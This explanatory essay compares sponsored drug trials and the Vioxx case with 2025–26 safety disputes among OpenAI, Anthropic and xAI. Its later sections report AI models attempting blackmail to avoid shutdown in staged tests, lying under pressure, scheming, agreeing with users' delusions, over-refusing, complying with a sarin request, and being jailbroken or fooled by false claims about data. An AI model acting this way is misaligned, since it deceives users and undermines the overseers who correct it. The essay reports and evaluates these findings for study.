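- **Speed.** A drug whose dose rises slowly looks weak in a short trial, and one whose dose rises quickly can cause more side effects.
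- **Patients.** Risperidone had been on sale for years before some of its competitors. Few trial reports said whether the researchers had excluded people whom it had already failed to help, and including such people would make it look worse.
- **The standard for a tie.** Some trials aimed to show only that a drug was not much worse than its competitor. Two of them set the bar at just over 60% of the competitor's effect. If the older drug lowered a symptom score by 20 points, a drug that lowered it by 13 could count as equivalent.
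- **Reporting.** Some reports described the sponsor's best results in detail and put bad results in a brief final sentence, or left out common side effects such as weight gain. Some sponsors presented one trial at several conferences under different lead authors, so it looked like several independent trials.

Heres and colleagues called most of these problems subtle and acknowledged they could not prove that any had changed a result. A reader who sees only one company's trials is still unlikely to notice them, because a dose that is slightly too high does not look deceptive.

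*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine. Sponsorship had little effect on these results. So two of the three wins in Heres's title probably reflected real differences in effectiveness, but quetiapine's win over olanzapine probably did not.

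In CATIE, a large trial paid for by the US government, olanzapine was the most effective drug but had the highest risk of metabolic problems such as weight gain. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that some critics attributed olanzapine's greater effectiveness to its relatively high dose. Patients on ziprasidone received an average dose about 30% below the equivalent of olanzapine's. Public funding removed the commercial motive, but it did not settle which doses would make the comparison fair.

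The pattern extends well beyond psychiatry. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. There was too little evidence to tell whether results on side effects were also skewed. By the usual measures of quality, the company-funded trials were no worse than the others, and they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which drug. A reader who checks only a trial's procedures will therefore miss much of the problem.

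### Vioxx and the heart attacks

In 1999 the drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, a prescription painkiller meant to relieve pain and inflammation with less harm to the stomach than aspirin or ibuprofen. Those older drugs block two enzymes that make prostaglandins, and one of these enzymes plays a large part in protecting the stomach. Vioxx mainly blocked the other enzyme.

Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 rheumatoid arthritis patients. Half took Vioxx, at twice the usual long-term dose, and half took naproxen, an older drug of the same type as ibuprofen. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. For every 100 patients treated with Vioxx for a year, 2.1 had an ulcer, bleeding or another serious problem in the stomach or upper gut, compared with 4.5 for every 100 treated with naproxen.

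But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The published article left out three of the 20 because they happened after the cutoff date for heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems. The journal later criticized this omission. Giving 1,000 patients Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would have prevented about 24 serious stomach problems and led to about 6 more heart attacks.

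Merck's explanation was that naproxen had protected the heart. This was reasonable in principle, because naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. The trial could not test it, since no patients took a placebo. The same result fits several combinations of benefit and harm:

| Heart attacks if patients took neither drug | Effect of naproxen | Effect of Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Prevents 80% | None |
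| 10 | Prevents 60% | Doubles the number |
| 4 | None | Multiplies the number by five |

Merck argued that patients on naproxen had fewer heart attacks than those on Vioxx because naproxen protected the heart. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have to be far more protective than aspirin, which had prevented 44% of first heart attacks in its best-known trial. But there were so few heart attacks that chance could have exaggerated the difference, and a smaller benefit from naproxen might have explained it. Merck also cited a combined analysis of its other trials, in which Vioxx patients had no more heart trouble than patients on a placebo or on painkillers other than naproxen.

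Merck wrongly presented a guess as a finding. In May 2001 it issued a press release confirming the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx. That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter calling this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the heart attacks in VIGOR. The agency accepted that naproxen might have protected patients, but objected that Merck had not told doctors that this was only a hypothesis or that Vioxx itself might cause clots. It also accused Merck of making unsupported claims that Vioxx was better than other painkillers. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described both the stomach benefit and the heart attacks.

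A later trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo gave a clearer answer. Merck gave about 2,600 patients either the ordinary dose of Vioxx or a placebo to test whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems occurred in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. An analysis of more than 600 trials, published in 2013, found that people taking high doses of naproxen had about the same risk of such problems as people taking a placebo, so any protection from naproxen probably explained little of the VIGOR result.

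Pfizer, which sold the similar drug Celebrex, responded to the withdrawal by saying that no completed study had shown an increased heart risk with its product. Less than three months later, researchers in a National Cancer Institute trial reported that high doses of Celebrex more than doubled the risk of serious heart problems. Pfizer was partly right to distinguish the two drugs. In a much larger trial published in 2016, moderate doses of Celebrex were no riskier for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. But in 2004 the company did not yet have the evidence to reassure people.

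### What a drug maker must prove

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prescription drug advertising and forbids a company to suggest that its drug is safer than another without substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience. In practice, the company usually needs well-controlled trials that compare the two drugs directly. Companies can win approval for most drugs by testing them against a placebo, so they often have no such trials and cannot lawfully advertise that their drug is safer, even if it is.

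The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles advertising for nonprescription drugs. *In the Matter of Sterling Drug, Inc., et al* (Federal Trade Commission, 1983) ordered Sterling, the maker of Bayer aspirin, not to call a painkiller proven superior without two well-controlled clinical tests. A claim of superiority that did not mention proof needed only a reasonable basis. *In the Matter of American Home Products Corporation, et al* (Federal Trade Commission, 1981) required American Home Products (AHP) to disclose that Anacin contained aspirin whenever it claimed that Anacin worked better than another product. *American Home Products Corp. v. F.T.C* (Adams, 1982) upheld the FTC's finding that AHP had presented its products' superiority as established. The FTC had opened both cases in February 1973, so AHP advertised Anacin for more than eight years before its order, and Sterling advertised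 Bayer for more than ten.

The FTC can win a case by pointing to a lack of evidence for a claim, but McNeil, suing under the Lanham Act, could not. McNeil could not prove that Anacin's claim to reduce inflammation was false, and Judge Stewart stopped that claim only because AHP had tied it to other claims that he found false.

These rules discourage companies from inventing an advantage and give competitors a reason to check each other's claims. They do much less about trials that use too high a dose of a competitor's drug, since such a trial can be well controlled and still unfair. Enforcement is also slow. The FDA sent its warning letter about 18 months after Merck learned of the heart attacks in VIGOR, and Vioxx stayed on sale for another three years, bringing in about $2.5 billion in 2003.

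In 2007 Merck agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement with people who said that Vioxx had harmed them, without admitting fault. By then it had won most of the cases that had gone to trial, partly because heart attacks are common and a patient can rarely prove what caused one. In 2011 it agreed to pay the government $950 million and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil part of the agreement settled allegations that Merck had misled doctors about how safe the drug was for the heart.

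## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accuse one another over safety practice

In 2025 and 2026, people at OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) criticized competitors' safety practices on social media, in a memo or in court. They faced no requirement like the one for drug companies, which need trials to support an advertisement that their product is safer than a rival's. Anyone could confirm that xAI had released a model without a safety report. Outsiders could check only part of what Anthropic's chief executive said about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, because only part of the contract was public. Musk's claim that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok was very hard to check and would have shown little even if true.

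### The missing report on Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything" during an hourlong demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

xAI published no system card, the document in which an AI company reports a model's safety tests and their results. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both objected on X. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, quotes Barak as saying he had been reluctant to post "since I work at a competitor." Marks called the release reckless and a break with the practice of other major AI companies.

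Readers could confirm the main point by looking for the report themselves, without trusting either man or sharing his idea of what makes AI safe. Nolan (2025) points out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI and other companies promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose their models' capabilities and be open about their risk assessments.

Marks went further than the evidence when he wrote that other companies "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment" and that xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results. Barak was more careful on this point and wrote that it was "unclear" whether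 xAI had done any safety training.

Barak also said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Anyone with an account could test this claim. An anonymous researcher on the online forum LessWrong did, and concluded that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails."

### What xAI published six weeks later

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, contained the kind of information the critics had asked for. These were some of the results for the version that xAI sold to software developers:

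| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% |
| The same requests with a jailbreak, an input meant to get around the safeguards | 0–1% |
| Harmful tasks with several steps that the model went along with | 14% |
| Questions on which it lied under pressure | 43% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions answered correctly | 60%, compared with 22% for human experts |

xAI disclosed that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes, and it named biology as the area of highest concern. It said it had added filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons.

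But xAI had tested the product it was selling in August, which had new instructions and filters. Readers could not learn from the results how Grok 4 had behaved in July or what xAI had known at launch.

The figure of 0% also depends on what xAI asked. About a week after the card appeared, a writer for the blog AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still complied with a request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent. Grok 4 later began refusing. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the writer suspected that xAI had tested only requests that stated a harmful purpose. The card supports this suspicion, because xAI described its questions as "demonstrating clear intent" to commit crimes. A model could refuse every such question and still comply with a dangerous request that stated no purpose.

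The same post criticized xAI for not reporting any attempt by testers to break the new safeguards. It also noted that xAI had credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing Grok 4's hacking ability, then removed the institute's name within two days. xAI kept the claim about outside testing and did not change the date on the document.

xAI had published a risk framework along with the card. It set a limit for releasing a model: the model had to lie on fewer than half of the questions in the test in which Grok 4 had lied on 43%. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied on 71.9%. xAI replied that people would use that model for programming, so the result was not a serious concern, but the framework made no exception for programming models. The breach was easy to spot because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

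Barak and Marks may have helped prompt the August card, but xAI had other reasons to publish it. In February 2025 it had released a draft framework and promised an update within three months, so the update was already overdue. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply on August 2, and xAI had customers there. The "MechaHitler" episode had also brought it a lot of bad publicity.

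xAI continued to publish cards for later models, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Both reused the refusal test from August 2025, which makes the models easier to compare but keeps any weakness in the test's questions.

### The critics' own employers

Marks acknowledged that OpenAI and Google had both recently released models before publishing their system cards, but argued that the two companies had at least tested their models and documented the results. xAI eventually published its report, also after releasing its model.

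OpenAI faced a more serious complaint in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own rules required safeguards at this rating against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rules but admitted that their wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

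A similar argument arose over Anthropic's policy, which required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a much more capable model. It published one for Claude Mythos on April 7, 2026, but some outside companies had already been using the model for weeks. The LessWrong post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that this probably broke the policy. A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, which they could not yet do. Gallagher adds that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

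None of this makes the criticism of xAI wrong. Barak and Marks were speaking about a document that did not exist at the time, and neither was responsible for his employer's whole record. But the cases suggest that xAI was an extreme example of an industry-wide habit. So does a later ranking, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that gave xAI a failing grade, OpenAI a C and Anthropic a C+.

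### Anthropic loses the Pentagon and OpenAI signs

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military came to use Claude on its classified networks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

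The talks failed over the wording. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), said the last offer included "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will." For example, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the Pentagon offered to promise human oversight and the ability to switch the system off "as appropriate," and Anthropic's lawyers thought those two words would let the Pentagon escape the promise.

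On February 27, 2026, Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut Claude out of defense work, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI had signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. He said the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its principle of human responsibility for the use of force.

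The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's." It added that other AI companies had weakened their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

Outsiders could not check this comparison, because neither company had published its full contract. Mowshowitz, who relied partly on private sources, reports that the classified version of Claude also refused some requests, that separate programs monitored its use, and that Anthropic engineers helped run it. If so, Anthropic already had some of the protections that OpenAI advertised as special. Mowshowitz did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed them.

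On March 4, The Information, a technology news site, published a 1,600-word memo that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written to his staff. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, Amodei called the kind of technical safeguards OpenAI was relying on "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater." Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, quotes him calling many of Altman's comments "straight up lies."

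### What the contract allowed

OpenAI published enough of the contract to check some of these claims. The table sets its public description beside the wording it released:

| Subject | OpenAI's description, February 28 | Contract wording released that day | Added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities," meaning the surveillance laws and orders listed | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
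| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to direct them independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing |
| Everything else | No high-stakes automated decisions | "All lawful purposes," except decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | Nothing |

The February wording did not cover a lawful kind of mass surveillance. US agencies may buy information about Americans, such as where their phones have been, from commercial data brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that using AI to analyze huge amounts of this data could amount to mass surveillance, and that no law forbids it. A contract that allows all lawful purposes therefore seems to allow it.

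OpenAI told the public otherwise. Its February statement gave a flat "No" to the question of whether the Pentagon could use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Asked about purchased data, Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyze it at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that her claim was false by citing a declassified government report on the practice. So Amodei had good grounds for saying the contract did not rule out what Anthropic feared. This does not show that Altman lied, because he may have misunderstood an agreement his company had negotiated in a few days.

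OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract on March 2, three days after Altman announced it. SFist's *Sam Altman Admits Friday Pentagon Deal Was Rushed* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday." He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy."

The new wording bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the wording went beyond existing law if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. But he described how a Pentagon lawyer could get around it, and he told The Intercept that he didn't trust OpenAI's account. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

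Experts without that connection found the same weak points. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) explains that the government usually describes its surveillance of Americans as incidental to surveillance of foreigners. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were Americans, the military tracked nearly a million Americans without "deliberately" tracking any. The government has also long argued that it conducts surveillance only when it collects data, so it could claim that searching data it already holds doesn't count. The EFF, a digital rights group, raised similar concerns about the words "intentionally" and "deliberately."

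On weapons, Amodei objected that Hegseth could change the Pentagon's policy on human control by himself. OpenAI answered that the contract froze the existing rules, and that its models would run only in data centers, so they could not power a fully autonomous weapon. The published wording gives a date for one Pentagon directive on weapons but not for the surveillance laws. Tillipman, who teaches government contract law, concluded that nobody could tell how well such a freeze would work without seeing the full agreement.

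OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use OpenAI's models. The company published no contract wording for this, and Mulligan told one critic that she had no obligation to share any. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

### What outsiders could not check

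Amodei's "80% safety theater" claim was about OpenAI's technical safeguards, which an outsider could in principle test. He argued that a model cannot determine whether a person is supervising it or whether the data it is given comes from Americans, so a user could often defeat its safeguards just by lying about the data. A tester could disguise surveillance tasks this way and count how many the model carried out. But these models were to run on classified networks, where independent researchers cannot publish such tests. The 80% figure was Amodei's impression, and his argument also applied to Claude.

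It was also unclear how much the safeguards could stop. The contract allowed all lawful uses, and Tillipman asks what would happen if the safeguards blocked one. Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them." He then made another claim about a rival's safety that nobody could check, predicting that a competitor, presumably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted.

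Motives were harder to verify. Amodei wrote that Altman was trying to make it easier for the government to punish Anthropic by "undercutting our public support." OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government that it opposed the supply chain designation. OpenAI might have said this because it wanted to help Anthropic, or because it wanted to look decent after just taking Anthropic's business.

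Amodei also blamed the dispute on politics. He contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a political group supporting Trump. Reporters can verify a donation, but it doesn't establish why the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Amodei alleged, more specifically, that the Pentagon had offered to accept those terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about analyzing "bulk acquired data." Mowshowitz gives a similar account, but the drafts needed to verify it were not public.

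As with the tobacco companies' internal papers, a private memo is better evidence than a press release of what an executive really thinks. This memo shows what Amodei believed about Altman that evening, but much less about Altman himself. Even as a record of Amodei's beliefs it has limits, because he apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on March 5, and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views." He added that Anthropic had not leaked the memo and that it was out of date, but he did not withdraw any particular claim. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the memo had angered people who had sympathized with Anthropic, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting the company's position.

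Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of its commitment than the memo, because the company gave up Pentagon business and accepted a legal fight that lasted for months. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reported a victory for Anthropic in California in August. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation a month later, by two votes to one. But the refusal also won customers. Some people boycotted OpenAI, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The State Department and other agencies switched from Anthropic to OpenAI.

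### Musk compares Grok with ChatGPT

Musk helped found OpenAI and later sued it, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In sworn testimony released in February 2026, he said that nobody had killed themselves because of Grok, but that people apparently had because of ChatGPT. The OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes*, an entry in an AI incident database, notes that he was citing lawsuits still in progress.

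Musk compared two counts without dividing either by the number of people at risk. ChatGPT had many times more users than Grok. Suppose that a small chatbot has one twentieth as many users as a large one, and that every user of either runs the same risk. The small chatbot would then have one case, on average, for every 20 at the large one, and often it would have none:

| Known cases at the large chatbot | Expected cases at the small one | Chance that the small one has none |
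|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |

If the large chatbot has 10 known cases, the small one could be six times as dangerous to each user and still have about a 1 in 20 chance of having none. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the small chatbot is harmless and a 50% chance that it is just as dangerous as the large one, learning that it has no known cases should raise the chance that it is harmless only to 62%.

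Even this gives the missing cases too much weight, because it assumes that every case becomes known. Relatives have to find the conversations and decide to speak about them, and reporters and lawyers probably look harder at the most famous product.

The count for ChatGPT has its own problem because a user's death is not enough to show that the chatbot contributed to it. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of every 100 million users of any product would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Users' conversations with the chatbot are much better evidence, and some of the lawsuits relied on them.

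A fair comparison would count cases per million users and adjust for who the users are, because people may turn to one chatbot for emotional support and to another for news. Testers could also write to each chatbot as a person in distress and count the dangerous replies, without waiting for deaths to occur. Barak's complaint that Grok gave advice on suicide methods was evidence of this kind, though he did not publish a systematic test. xAI later began reporting how its models handled requests about self-harm, for example in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. It corrected some of those figures five days after the date on its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

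Musk had also picked a harm for which he knew of no case involving Grok, much as Tylenol's maker left liver damage off its checklist. Axios' report on the 2026 trial of his lawsuit, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, noted that Grok had posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children. A parent choosing between the two chatbots would want to know about those harms too.

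At the trial Musk testified that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. When William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe, a standard that xAI would also fail.

Savitt then asked about OpenAI's "safety card," an informal name for a system card. "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk replied. His own company had by then published several such documents, each called a "model card." The exchange suggests that Musk had not based his view of OpenAI on its published test results, or at least that he did not want to discuss them. It is weak evidence about which company's models were safer, and Savitt's job was to make Musk look insincere.

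### Speaking up for human control

Axios reported on November 25, 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. That month Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, each spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge. They seemed to be drawing a comparison with Anthropic, though neither named it.

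Neither mentioned Anthropic, but someone who had followed the story could easily conclude that their own companies would keep humans in control and that Anthropic might not. Altman had done something similar in March, when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. The makers of Anacin and Tylenol surveyed people about their advertisements, but nobody surveyed the audience on either of these occasions, so we can only guess how many people took the remarks as an accusation.

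Taken literally, the November statements carry almost no information about safety, because nearly any AI company would say it wants humans in charge. The implied claim about Anthropic is more substantial, but the evidence for it was thin, since some employees' predictions are not company policy and Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Outsiders would learn more from testing whether each company's models accept correction and shutdown.

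Amodei responded in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, a Newsweek report published the same month. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favored surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but driving a car involves life-or-death decisions, and so do many military tasks. The distinction doesn't settle how many such tasks a society can hand over before AI is in effect governing it.

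## AI companies test rivals' models and warn about open ones

An AI company can test a competitor's model much as any customer can, so it can base its safety claims on test results rather than on missing documents or suspected motives. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a Chinese competitor's model, and Anthropic's chief executive announced the result without giving any figures.

### A bioweapons claim without data

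The competitor was DeepSeek, which had released R1 in January. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run or alter them. In an interview *ChinaTalk* published on February 5 (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said that Anthropic tests whether models will provide information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find on Google or in textbooks. According to the transcript, he said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever."

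He did not say which version Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked, what the model had scored or which models had done better. Anthropic had good reason to keep the questions private, since they could help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass. But it could have released the scores and model names without those risks.

The claim also did not specify what "worst" meant. A model can score badly on such a test because it knows a lot about weapons or because it refuses nothing, and a model that refuses nothing may still give useless answers. Amodei's complaint was about refusals. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way," though they might be within a year or two.

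Amodei had a stake in the subject. He had recently published an essay arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, and in the same interview he recommended banning sales of another chip. In ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, one Chinese commentator agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony." But Amodei also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which would have made DeepSeek a stronger competitor.

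Because R1's weights were public, outsiders could test whether it refused dangerous questions, but they could not check how it ranked among the models Anthropic had tested. Written answers to a House committee after a June 2025 hearing contain a milder version of the claim, that R1 "rarely refused" questions relevant to dangerous national security issues (U.S. Congress, 2025). These answers probably come from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who testified at the hearing, so they are not independent confirmation.

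### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the connection that Anthropic's testing tools best supported.

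All of these models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests before they reach it. The results therefore describe the models' own behavior, and customers using the finished products might have had more protection.

These were some of the main findings. Anthropic's are based on a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

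| Tester | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Obeying the developer when a user pushes the other way | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored above Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 well below |
| OpenAI | Scheming, such as lying about a failed task | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies |
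| Anthropic | Helping with drug synthesis, weapons or terrorism | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than Claude or o3 |
| Anthropic | Agreeing with a user's delusions | Most frequent in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 |
| Anthropic | Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Every model tried it in some staged scenarios |
| Anthropic | Refusing when it should have helped | o3 did so in about 4% of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |

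Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned (roughly, more likely to behave as its developers and users intend) than its own Opus 4 on most measures. A company has little reason to publish that about a competitor unless its tests found it, so this is stronger evidence than Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4o. OpenAI's finding that Claude was best at following the developer's instructions deserves extra weight for the same reason.

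Both companies also reported faults that their products shared, which Barclay's competitors had not done. Anthropic reported that every model, including its own, would sometimes attempt blackmail in a staged scenario with a strong incentive and an obvious opportunity. Because the scenario was set up this way, the result does not show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

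### Refusing to answer or answering wrongly

A safety ranking can depend heavily on the choice of measure, as the results on factual questions show. OpenAI asked the models about real people and other facts without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and gave more right answers, but they also made up more wrong ones, which researchers call hallucinations. On one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

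Suppose two models each get half of their answers right, but one refuses much more often:

| Out of 100 questions | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 70 | 10 |
| Right | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong | 15 | 45 |

The cautious model's maker can truthfully advertise that its model gives a third as many false answers, and the bold model's maker can say that its model gives three times as many correct ones. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and the bold model is better if a wrong answer does less. A patient asking about a drug dose might reasonably choose differently from a person settling a bet.

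OpenAI wrote that refusals limited Claude's usefulness, but it counted a refusal as better than a wrong answer, and it disclosed that o3 and o4-mini had done worse than the older GPT-4o on the questions about people. It also noted that all the models did very well on such questions once they could search the web, so the gap probably mattered less to most users than one would think from the figures.

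### Whose tests were fair

heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that each company applied its own procedures, so readers cannot compare the two reports directly. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it was not aiming for an "apples-to-apples" comparison.

Some of OpenAI's tests probably favored Claude over OpenAI's own models, though one would expect a company's tests to favor its own models, as sponsored drug trials often favor the sponsor's drug. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI's testers had searched for conversations that fooled particular models, then replayed them to Claude. If 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed against an OpenAI model, and Claude is just as easy to fool but by different attacks, those 100 might succeed against Claude only 10 times. Claude would then look ten times as robust without being any more robust. OpenAI said that Claude's good result was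 to be expected for this reason. It had also developed nearly all of the scheming scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models.

Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which could have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. It also relied heavily on Claude models to summarize and score the conversations, and a Claude model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. o3 did well anyway, but a bias against OpenAI's models could explain part of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's weaker performers.

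OpenAI also had trouble with automatic scoring. Its jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model, and a program graded the replies. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the supposed failures, they concluded that most of the difference came from grading mistakes. The program scored blunt refusals correctly but often marked a reply as harmful when the model had politely steered the user toward something legal, which Claude did more often. If OpenAI had published only the scores, they would have looked accurate while overstating its own models' advantage.

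The reports were useful largely because each company knew the other would publish on the same day and could dispute a careless result. They also described their methods and gave examples, and Anthropic released testing materials for others to use. In its report, OpenAI replied to Anthropic's criticism by accepting that its models had helped too readily with harmful requests and saying its new model, GPT-5, was much better. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, which came out in early August, so the statement about GPT-5 was an ordinary company claim about its own product.

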